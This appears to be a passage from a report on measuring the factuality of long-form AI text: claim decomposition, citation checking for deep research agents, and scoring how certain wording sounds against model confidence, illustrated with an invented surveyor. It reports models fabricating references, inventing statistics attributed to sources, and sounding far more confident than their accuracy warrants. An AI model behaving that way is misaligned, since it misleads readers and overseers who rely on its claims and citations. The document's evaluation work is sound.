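Every claim in the model's paragraph can be checked, so none needs to be dropped. If the model had called her charts beautiful, or asked the reader to imagine a winter at sea, those sentences could be dropped, because no document could confirm or refute them. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as claims can penalize a model unfairly. The claim about the uncle has to stay because a letter or an apprenticeship record could settle who taught her, even though nobody has found one. An evaluator who drops every claim they can't find evidence for will delete the guesses, which are the claims that most need attention.

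A checker who labels a claim "supported" should be able to point to a passage that establishes it, and one who labels it "contradicted" should be able to point to a passage that conflicts with it. "Not found" means only that the search turned up neither, so the checker should note where they looked. The claim about pay takes more judgement, and is "supported" only because it includes the word "probably". Another checker might disagree, so two people should label part of the sample independently. When Min and colleagues did this for a tenth of their data, the pairs agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

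Each claim should also keep a link to its original sentence, because scoring how certain the text sounds requires the exact wording.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore set the pattern for later methods. It scores an answer by the fraction of its claims that are supported, and a model by the average over its answers. The answers were biographies. InstructGPT split each one into claims, freelancers corrected the split, and other freelancers used English Wikipedia to label every claim "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". Irrelevant claims count toward the total, so they lower the score. Among the versions available in early 2023, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, well behind ChatGPT and PerplexityAI.

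Labelling by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated the work, using retrieval from Wikipedia and a language model as judge. They report an error rate below 2% for the overall score. The judge can be wrong about individual claims more often than this, because wrongly passing one claim and wrongly failing another cancel out in the average.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, restates three assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia but would not hold for a history of a disputed border.

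SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims with Google Search, so it can handle subjects that Wikipedia covers badly. *HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE's judge as a version of GPT-3.5. SAFE also comes with a score that rewards completeness, because a model can get a perfect FActScore by writing one well-supported sentence. This score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Precision is the share of claims with support, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, up to a maximum of 1. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 95.0 to 66.4 when K was raised from 64 to 178.

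In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that FActScore and SAFE treat every statement as checkable, although most long answers contain statements that are not. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with all the details of time and place needed to identify it, and that reliable outside sources could confirm. By this definition, "Vestergren published her depth chart of Norrvik Sound in 1904" is a single claim. Song and colleagues tested 16 models and found that a model's score on one kind of task, such as biography, did not necessarily predict its score on another.

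Later work has mostly corrected these methods without replacing them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge. It sets K to the tested models' median number of supported claims in each subject area, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the test. *TriQua* (2026) changes the unit to a subject, a relation and an object, with optional qualifiers, so "Vestergren published a chart" can carry the date 1904 without a second claim. In its comparison, VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand alone, but the original text entailed them less often. Adding context to a claim can introduce information that the original text did not state.

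### Errors that come from the checking

Splitting a claim too finely can lose the connection between its facts. If a checker separates "engineers used Vestergren's charts" from "engineers rebuilt the quay at Norrvik", both could be true of different engineers on different projects, so confirming each doesn't show that the charts were used to rebuild the quay. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this conflict between isolating facts and restoring the context they need, and proposes gathering evidence for the parts but judging it against the whole claim. Leaving claims whole can also cause errors. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker often accepted claims with several parts when it had evidence for only some of them.

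Splitting a text into claims can also lose what the text implies. "She quarrelled over her salary in May. She left in May" suggests a motive without stating one, and a checker looking at each sentence separately would label both "supported". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out more generally that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead. The survey found no criterion that guarantees a split preserves truth, and it reports mixed evidence on whether splitting helps.

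Errors in splitting sometimes have little effect on scores. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, includes a manual review of 120 splits. Eleven had problems, and five of those slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the eleven changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120.

A lost hedge matters more when the subject is overconfidence. Suppose the splitter drops the hedge from the claim about pay, leaving "Vestergren left over a dispute about pay". The memoir does not establish that, so a strict checker labels the claim "not found" instead of "supported", and the paragraph loses credit for its one careful sentence. Anyone who scores certainty from the shortened claim will also record the sentence as a flat assertion.

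Treating "not found" as false inflates the error count. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the PerplexityAI claims labelled "not supported" and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. Another seven were missing from the relevant pages, including a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. The rest were subjective or irrelevant, or came from mistakes by the labellers or in Wikipedia. A fact's absence from a source is evidence against it only if the source would have included it. Vestergren's absence from a staff register would count against her having worked at the office, but her uncle's absence would not count against a claim about him, because the register would have no reason to list him.

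Adding easy facts to a text can raise its score without correcting its serious errors. In its five-claim form, the Vestergren paragraph has a precision of 0.6 and, with K set to 8, an F1 of 0.46. Five more true sentences about the location of Norrvik and the purpose of a depth chart would raise the precision to 0.8 and the F1 to 0.89, even though the false date and the guess about the uncle would remain. SAFE's procedure may encourage this padding because, as *FactAlign* (2024) notes, it adds to each prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. Scoring the most important claims separately would reveal the padding.

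An automated checker may also share the mistakes of the model it checks. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up the uncited claims in reports from six systems. Each model gave three verdicts per claim, and the majority decided. Both models were also among the systems tested, and they had the highest accuracy, at 96.1% and 98.5%. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest, at 82.2%.

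The Gemini models may have deserved those scores. Google's Deep Research product, which also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 92.2%, so any bias towards Gemini was not uniform. But a model that learned a wrong date in training may accept the same date when it checks, and six votes from two closely related models are not independent. Using a checker from another developer reduces this risk, as does requiring every verdict to quote a passage that a person can inspect.

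Software can make the final judgement on arithmetic. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which takes figures from company filings and uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of mathematical statements is consistent. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92.

### Whether the cited source exists

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, does not support the claim, or supports it but is weak evidence. Each failure needs a different check, and only the check for whether the source exists can be mostly automated.

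Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the links in models' answers work. When a link was dead, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not. Ten systems, all built on models from 2024 and 2025, answered a set of research questions, and their answers contained about 23,000 links. (The abstract gives 53,090, which doesn't match the counts for the ten systems.) Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated.

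Deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that added a single search to an ordinary answer. The difference comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links and hallucinated 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

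Rao and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, but a real page that went offline before the archive copied it would also count as hallucinated, which raises the rates.

In a larger test with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

The three models removed most of their dead links when they were given a tool that tests links and could revise their answers. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors left another 10% to 20% of links unclassified. Even when a link works, the page may not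 support the claim.

Fabricated references have also reached published papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a 2026 audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references. According to Practical Neurology, the rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The audit could not determine whether AI tools, paper mills or deliberate misconduct caused the rise, and it did not estimate how many fakes it had missed. A checker who finds a doubtful reference also listed in another paper's bibliography should still look for the work itself.

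### Whether the source supports the claim

In July 2025, Li and colleagues collected reports on 100 topics taken from published survey articles and used GPT-4o to compare each cited statement with its source. The source supported 78.9% of cited statements from OpenAI's Deep Research and 72.9% from Google's. The rates were lower for the same developers' ordinary models with search tools added. The rate was only 31.4% for o3, the model that OpenAI's Deep Research ran on. The software that controls how a model searches and writes therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the comparison was uneven because Li and colleagues limited the ordinary models to five uses of the search tools.

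*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine search and deep research systems in August 2025. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and marked those relevant to the question. A language model then compared every statement with every source the system listed, whether or not the answer cited that source for the statement. A relevant statement counted as unsupported only if none of the sources supported it. The table gives the results for the deep research systems and for GPT-5's ordinary web search.

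| System | Statements per answer | Relevant statements | Relevant statements without support | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 34.9 | 41.1% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
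| Perplexity Deep Research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The individual figures, which range from 12.5% to 97.5%, are less reliable than they look. Perplexity's 97.5% is based on only about seven relevant statements per answer. It is also hard to reconcile with the 58% of its citations that were accurate, unless nearly all the accurate ones were attached to irrelevant statements. In both GPT-5 rows, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although they measure different things and there is no reason they should. The judge's verdicts on support correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators. The researchers were also unable to read about 15% of the sources, so a statement whose only support was behind a paywall would count as unsupported.

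Of the 303 questions, 168 were about debated issues and leaned towards one side, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. For these, a language model also rated how confident the answers sounded. Perplexity's ordinary search gave very confident answers more than 90% of the time, and over 83% of its answers presented only one side. Deep research systems were less assertive, and fewer than 20% of each system's answers were both one-sided and rated at the top of the confidence scale. The share was 5.6% for Perplexity Deep Research and zero for Copilot, even though these two systems had the most unsupported statements, so a cautious tone did not indicate better sourcing.

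### Where citation errors arise

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces citation errors through three open-source research systems that ranked at the top of a public leaderboard in May 2026. Each system divides the work among several *agents*, language models with separate tasks. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

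For each faulty sentence in a report, the researchers first tested the agent that wrote it. A language model looked for support in the material that the agent had received. If it found none, the agent had invented the content. If it found support, the model checked whether the supporting material had citations and whether the sentence kept them. When the sentence passed all these tests, the researchers repeated them on the agent at the previous stage.

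*Citation recall* is the share of sentences needing a citation whose cited sources support them. It was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports. Only about 31% of AI-Q's errors were inventions. In the rest, the content matched the agent's material but the citations were missing or incomplete, so low citation recall doesn't mean that a report is mostly invented. Similarly, the contractor's letter supports the claim about the Norrvik quay, but the citation points elsewhere.

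Fabrications accounted for 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors. Its orchestrator repeatedly made up precise statistics and attributed them to sources that did not contain them. This may be because TrajectoryKit uses a much smaller model than the other two systems, but the researchers did not test the same system with different models.

Errors were most common where an agent combined several documents. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages copied from a single page had an error, compared with 62.0% of the sampled sentences in summaries of several pages and 70.8% of those in the researcher's notes. Giving the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 questions. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. These gains are promising but uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of three to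 four points. The automated verdicts also matched human ones on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

### Weak sources and health answers

A source can support a claim and still be poor evidence for it. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations were to Reddit, where a post can match a claim word for word even if it is only a stranger's guess. Wikipedia can also mislead. Min and colleagues examined a PerplexityAI claim that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a first-time director. Wikipedia's text agreed, but a table there listed only one award, and the news article cited in the text did not support the claim.

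ReportBench roughly measures source quality by the share of a report's references that also appear in the expert survey on the same topic. This share was 38.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 14.5% for Google's. Experts sometimes leave out good sources, so a low share suggests weak sources but doesn't prove it. For an important claim, a checker should record who wrote the source, how they could have known the claim was true, and whether a second source is independent or just repeats the first.

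Stating weakly supported claims confidently is especially risky in medicine. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarizes an audit published in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% were highly problematic. Most of the highly problematic answers were to open-ended questions. Nearly all the answers sounded certain and had few caveats, and the chatbots refused to answer only twice. References were 40% complete on average, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

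The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the 50% figure doesn't estimate how chatbots perform in everyday use. The models they tested are also old. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a 2026 study of chatbot answers about a wrist injury, found an inaccurate or misleading statement in eight of 44 answers. Four of those answers came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. None came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and the researchers judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful. A small test on one injury can't show that chatbots have improved in general, but it shows that the 2025 results shouldn't be applied to current systems without a new test.

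Some later models still fabricated references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports fabrication rates ranging from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids fabrication but leaves readers no sources to check. Because the ranges are so wide, a single fabrication rate for all chatbots is of little use.

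### Linking key claims to evidence

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research systems should link every key claim to the evidence for it while they write. An agent can now produce a report in minutes, but a careful reader may need hours to work out which passage supports which sentence. They propose four measures:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source.
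- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

Contradiction transparency covers cases where the cited source supports a claim but the system has also read evidence against it. A check of individual citations would miss these. Suppose a library catalogue dated Vestergren's chart to 1904, but the system had also read the title page, which gave 1907. A report that gave 1904 and cited the catalogue would pass the citation check, even though the system had better evidence that the date was wrong.

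Rasheed and colleagues argue that a reader needs to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is right. They are replying to critics who expect larger models to make links between claims and sources unnecessary. Activity logs, which others think are enough, show which pages a system opened but not which passage supports a sentence.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking a report by hand afterwards can take more effort than generating it, while software can check stored links in milliseconds. These fast checks can still be wrong, because the software has to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and DeepTRACE's judge agreed only moderately with people on that. Rasheed and colleagues' definition of an auditable system also requires checking to take far less effort than generating the report. That is unrealistic for a person checking something a machine wrote in minutes,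 and it would be fairer to compare checking with the time needed to do the research by hand.

Human checking is expensive when the evidence is complex. Min and colleagues paid only about $4 to check a biography with 26 to 41 facts, or 10 to 15 cents per fact, because most of the evidence was on Wikipedia. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators, who were paid $35 an hour, needed about ten minutes to compare each sentence with an agent's material and classify any error. At that rate, checking the average GPT-5 Deep Research answer in DeepTRACE, which has 142 statements, would take about 24 hours and cost over $800.

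Few publishers could check every claim in every report, so it makes sense to start with the claims the conclusions depend on and any names, dates and causes that later sentences rely on. Checking fifteen such claims would take two and a half hours. Also checking a random sample of the rest would give an estimate of how many errors remain.

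## Measuring how certain the text sounds and how certain the model is

Checking a biography against sources shows which claims are supported by evidence. To find out whether the writing reflects that difference, an evaluator also needs to score each claim's decisiveness (how certain the text sounds) and the model's intrinsic confidence in it (how certain the model is). Automated judges have done worse at scoring decisiveness, even though it should be easier because anyone can read the wording.

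### Scoring the wording

People can rate decisiveness directly. The evaluator shows a rater the claim and the paragraph it came from, without the sources, and asks how likely the claim is to be true, judging only from the wording. The rater should know nothing about the subject, because someone who has seen the 1907 title page of Thora Vestergren's chart can't judge "in 1904" on its wording alone. The evaluator needs more than one rater because readers differ. For this reason, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked decisiveness scores against averages from groups of people rather than their own reading.

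Human rating is slow, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Yona and colleagues had Gemini Ultra score how certain each answer sounds, giving it the question, the answer and a few scored examples. In one example, an answer about a television series begins with "I think" and scores 0.8. In another, the answer "either the first or second episode" is split into two claims that score 0.5 each. Some earlier work had recorded only whether a hedge was present, which puts "I'm almost sure" in the same category as "I have no idea, but".

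Liu and Cohan tested how well such a judge matches human readers. They took 110 sentences for each of 16 common phrases, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score them, and compared the average scores with the probabilities that people assigned to the phrases in a 2023 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider. The table shows nine of the 16 phrases.

| Phrase | Median reader | Middle half of readers | Judge's average |
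|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Highly likely | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.90 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Likely | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Probably | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Better than even | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.64 |
| About even | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Probably not | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 |

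The judge's average fell within the middle half of readers' answers for 13 of the 16 phrases. The judge scored the other three, "better than even", "about even" and "probably not", too high.

Results were weaker on a harder test, in which Liu and Cohan had eight models score 800 texts of varying length and subject, using human ratings that other researchers had collected for comparison. The correlation with the average human rating ranged from 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.68 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5 reached only 0.55, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge. The correlations probably dropped because the certainty of a whole text seldom depends on one stock phrase. A biography is more like the 800 texts than the phrase list, so anyone using a model to judge biographies should also have people rate a sample of them and report how well the two sets of ratings agree.

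### How far readers differ

A quarter of those surveyed put "likely" at 0.65 or lower, and another quarter put it at 0.75 or higher. They disagreed more about "we believe", which a quarter put at 0.65 or lower and another quarter at 0.85 or higher. One reader could therefore take the sentence about Vestergren as a fair guess, while another could take it as nearly settled.

A decisiveness of 0.7 for "probably" describes a typical reader, so small differences between scores mean little. If one model's biographies average 0.82 and another's 0.85, the gap is smaller than the disagreement between readers over a single word. Liu and Cohan also note that people use hedges differently across languages and cultures, so the values in the table may not suit a translated biography or readers from another country.

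### Claims with no marker

Most claims in a typical model-written biography have no marker, so the value assigned to flat statements affects the average more than any other. The Vestergren example used 0.95 rather than the obvious 1.0, on the view that few readers take any sentence as beyond doubt. Because this difference applies to nearly every claim, it shifts the final score by almost 0.05. An evaluator should fix the value in advance, ideally from raters' answers about a sample of flat sentences, and report it with the results.

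Liu and Cohan treat the absence of a hedge as its own marker and measure how confident the model is when it leaves hedges out, so they don't have to choose a value. This works for studying the model, but it doesn't measure how a reader interprets the sentence.

The evaluator also has to decide which claims a marker covers. In "She probably left the office over a dispute about pay", "probably" applies to the motive, while the claim that she left is stated without doubt. An opening such as "Little is known about her early life" may cast doubt on several sentences after it. A judge given each claim alone will miss both effects, which is another reason to keep every claim linked to its original paragraph.

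### Certainty that markers miss

Exact figures can make a text sound well researched. "On 3 May 1904" suggests more strongly than "in the early 1900s" that someone has seen a document. Causal links can have a similar effect. "She left because of a dispute about pay" presents a motive as known, whereas replacing "because of" with "after" would give only the order of events. None of these phrases contains a hedge or a booster such as "clearly".

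The two studies of markers don't show how much these cues matter. Yona and colleagues limited their study to explicit hedges. Liu and Cohan looked only at markers and warn that markers may not capture all the uncertainty expressed in longer writing. Neither study varied the precision of a figure or the strength of a causal link while keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

In a simple version of such a test, three groups of readers would each see one wording, "published in 1904", "published on 3 May 1904" or "published in the early 1900s", and give the probability that the statement is true. The exact date can't be more probable than the vaguer statements it implies. If readers still rated it higher, the precision of the wording would have raised their ratings, and a search for markers would have missed this effect. The same design would work for "after" and "because of", since anyone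 who left because of a dispute also left after it began.

### Three ways to estimate the model's confidence

An evaluator can estimate a model's intrinsic confidence by asking it the same question again, by reading the probabilities it assigns to words, or by asking it to state its confidence as a number. These methods require very different amounts of computation, which the table compares for a biography with 30 claims.

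| Method | What the evaluator needs | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Permission to rerun the model | 20 new biographies and 600 comparisons | An error that the model repeats looks like knowledge |
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's internal probabilities | Almost none | The result depends on phrasing as well as content |
| Verbalized confidence | An ordinary chat window | 30 short numbers | The result depends on how the evaluator asks |

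### Asking again

Yona and colleagues designed their sampling method for short answers with one claim each. Liu and Cohan use a version that suits longer text better. It compares each sentence of the original answer with the whole of every new answer, so the new answers don't have to make the same claims in the same order. If the judge finds the comparison does not apply, the new answer counts as half a contradiction.

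Automated judges are good at deciding whether two answers contradict each other, such as "1961" and "1962", which is much easier than deciding how sure a paragraph sounds. On 100 examples, the confidence scores from Yona and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. Liu and Cohan's judge agreed with human annotators on 98% of a sample of 300.

The estimate is still rough. If 11 of 20 new answers agree with a claim, the 95% interval for the model's long-run rate of agreement runs from about 0.34 to 0.74. A score for one claim therefore deserves little weight, though averages over many claims will be steadier. Liu and Cohan cite earlier work in which using more than 20 samples brought little improvement.

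The confidence score also depends on the rules for counting agreement. Yona and colleagues instruct their judge that a refusal does not contradict anything, so a model that gives a birth year once and declines to answer the next 20 times would get a confidence of 1.0. They also count "Hawaii" as compatible with "Honolulu", because models often add or omit detail. This is reasonable, but it means vague claims tend to score higher than precise ones.

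Answers can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. A model asked when Vestergren left the survey office might correctly give the date she resigned in one answer and her last day at work in another, without being uncertain about either. Yona and colleagues excluded ambiguous questions from their test. That isn't possible with a biography, which has no questions to exclude, so the evaluator has to check whether conflicting answers refer to the same event.

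The most serious weakness of measuring certainty by repeated sampling is that a model can make the same error every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on general-knowledge questions and drew three more answers to each. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight appeared in all three new answers. The repeated errors included one about the identity of a boxer and one about the origin of the ambulance.

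Using three samples exaggerates the problem a little, because a wrong answer that the model gives 80% of the time will appear in all three about half the time. Twenty samples would probably reveal some disagreement. If the model has learned only the wrong date, however, more sampling just gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that date. Checking whether the claim is true requires a source.

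### Reading the probabilities

A model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can look up the one for "1961" without generating more text. The probabilities are available for open-weight models, but not always from commercial services.

A token probability measures how likely a particular string is, so it can be low even when the model is sure of the fact. If a model divides its probability evenly between "1961" and "August 1961", each gets half, although both give the same year. In continuous prose, an error can also get a high probability because it follows from an earlier one. If a biography has already given a wrong year of birth and the subject's age at death, the model may assign a very high probability to the wrong year of death that these imply.

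Researchers define a model's confidence in different ways, even on multiple-choice tests where the answer is a single letter. Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.1 to "B", 0.02 to the other letters combined, and nearly all the rest to words like "The". Its confidence in B is 0.1 by the raw definition, but about 0.83 if only the valid letters are counted. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated calibration error both ways for 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. The two results differed by 0.149 on average. In one case, the model looked badly calibrated by the raw definition, with an error of 0.891, and well calibrated by the other, with an error of 0.066.

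A related method, called P(True), shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "true". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used it on the multiple-choice questions for which they also collected stated confidence. In chat format, the average calibration error across their six tuned models was 0.29 for P(True), compared with 0.50 for ratings on a verbal scale and 0.61 for percentages. In the study of DeepSeek and Sonnet, P(True) is instead a number that the model writes when asked about its answer in a second message, so the two papers' P(True) results are not comparable.

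### Asking for a number

Verbalized confidence is the easiest estimate to get, but the 2026 audits differ on how reliable it is. The worst results come from Karmakar and Chatterjee, who tested five models with three to eight billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question, the models answered 16% to 29% correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Gemma-3-4B was right 16% of the time and stated about 94% confidence.

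The models' token probabilities were much less inflated than their stated confidence, which was 25 to 60 points higher on the same questions. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, every model still overstated its confidence, so the result isn't due to a single prompt.

Part of the gap could come from the scoring. Karmakar and Chatterjee took the first character of each reply as the model's answer. This rule failed on another test, ARC-Challenge, when a prompt asked the models to reason first, because their replies began with words like "The" or "Let". Average measured accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, and searching the same replies for the final answer recovered nearly all the loss. If any of the prompts behind the MMLU-Pro figures had a similar effect, they would have lowered measured accuracy and widened the gap.

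On the four easier tests, stated confidence was usually about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and sometimes better. The extreme overconfidence appeared where the models were mostly wrong. That pattern is worrying for biographies of obscure people, where doubt matters most, although results on multiple-choice exams are only weak evidence about biographies.

Some models don't reliably give their confidence as a number. When asked to judge whether film reviews were positive, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in just 0.2% of its replies to one version of the prompt, though it often complied with other versions. An evaluator who drops the unreadable replies without reporting them may end up describing a handful of unusual cases, so evaluators should report the share of usable replies alongside the average.

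The audit of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 is far more favourable. After corrections to the answer key, the models got 91% and 92% of 99 questions right, and the calibration errors of their stated confidence were only 0.029 and 0.048. Stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement among three new answers managed 0.765 and 0.790, at a higher cost. (Three samples can produce only four different scores, so the comparison is harsher on sampling than one with 20 would be.)

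The wording of the request still affected the scores. The researchers kept each answer fixed and asked about it in different ways, including asking for the probability that it was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A publisher that sent every claim scoring below 0.8 to a fact-checker would send a different set after a harmless edit to the prompt.

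The same study's small audit of biographies is more relevant. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people. Among the 88 claims that could be settled using Wikipedia, the AUROC was 0.884, yet one of the five false claims had a confidence of at least 0.90. Sonnet checked the claims and marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts after reading the evidence, leaving five.

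The figure of 60 to 78 points can't be assumed to hold for frontier models. The two audits used models of different sizes and questions of different difficulty, so we can't tell which caused the difference in results. The small models also did much better on easy tests, and neither audit gave Sonnet or DeepSeek a set of questions they would mostly get wrong. The good results are also imprecise, because they are based on only eight or nine errors per model. The sensitivity to wording is more likely to apply to frontier models, since it appeared in both audits.

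Testing on trivia questions may also make confidence scores look more useful than they are for biographies. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies, while 0.70 to 0.85 is typical of the other results they review for factual questions. GPT-4o-mini is an older and smaller model, so its result doesn't show how well current systems do, but it is a reason to test their confidence scores on biographies before trusting them.

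### Comparing the wording with the model's confidence

Yona and colleagues join the two measurements in a faithfulness score. For each claim, the evaluator takes the difference between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, ignoring its sign. The score is one minus the average difference over the n claims in the text:

> faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model writes that someone was "born in 1961". The evaluator samples 20 more answers. Eleven agree and nine give other years, so the intrinsic confidence is 0.55. If the model gave the year without hedging, with a decisiveness of 1.0, the two values differ by 0.45 and the score is 0.55. If it wrote "probably born in 1961", with a decisiveness of 0.7, the difference falls to 0.15 and the score rises to 0.85.

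Being less specific can have the same effect as a hedge. If 18 of the 20 answers fall between 1960 and 1963, then "born in the early 1960s" has an intrinsic confidence of 0.9, and stating it without a hedge scores 0.9. The score improves because the model is more confident in the vaguer claim.

The score also penalizes too much doubt. Readers take "improbable" to mean about 0.10, so calling 1961 "improbable" would be 0.45 too low and would score 0.55, the same as the flat statement. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's wording is too confident or too doubtful should also report the average signed difference.

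For the five claims in the Vestergren paragraph, the differences are 0.05 for the year she joined, 0.65 for the uncle, and zero for the other three. The average is 0.14, which gives a respectable-looking faithfulness score of 0.86, but nearly all the loss comes from the guess about the uncle. A list of the claims with the largest differences would be more useful to an editor than the average, although it would omit the false date of 1904, because the model is as sure of that date as the text sounds.

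### Averaging over levels of confidence

The plain average is a flawed way to compare models. If a text never hedges and each unhedged claim counts as 1.0, its faithfulness equals the model's average intrinsic confidence. A model could score 0.95 on unhedged biographies of celebrities and 0.55 on unhedged biographies of obscure surveyors, even though its wording is equally insensitive to doubt in both cases.

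Yona and colleagues correct for this with *conditional mean faithful generation* (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and give every band equal weight. The lowest-confidence band therefore counts as much as the highest, however few answers it contains. They exclude refusals, which contain no claim to score.

For a model that never hedges, the lowest band scores about 0.05, the next about 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, which averages to 0.5. Researchers therefore treat 0.5 as the baseline, and Liu and Cohan describe it as the score when decisiveness has no relation to confidence.

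That description is right for a model that states everything flatly, but not in general. Suppose a model puts "probably" in front of every claim, giving each a decisiveness of 0.7. The average difference over the ten bands is 0.29, so its cMFG is 0.71. A model that gives every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 scores 0.75. Both models score well above the baseline, even though their wording doesn't vary with how certain they are.

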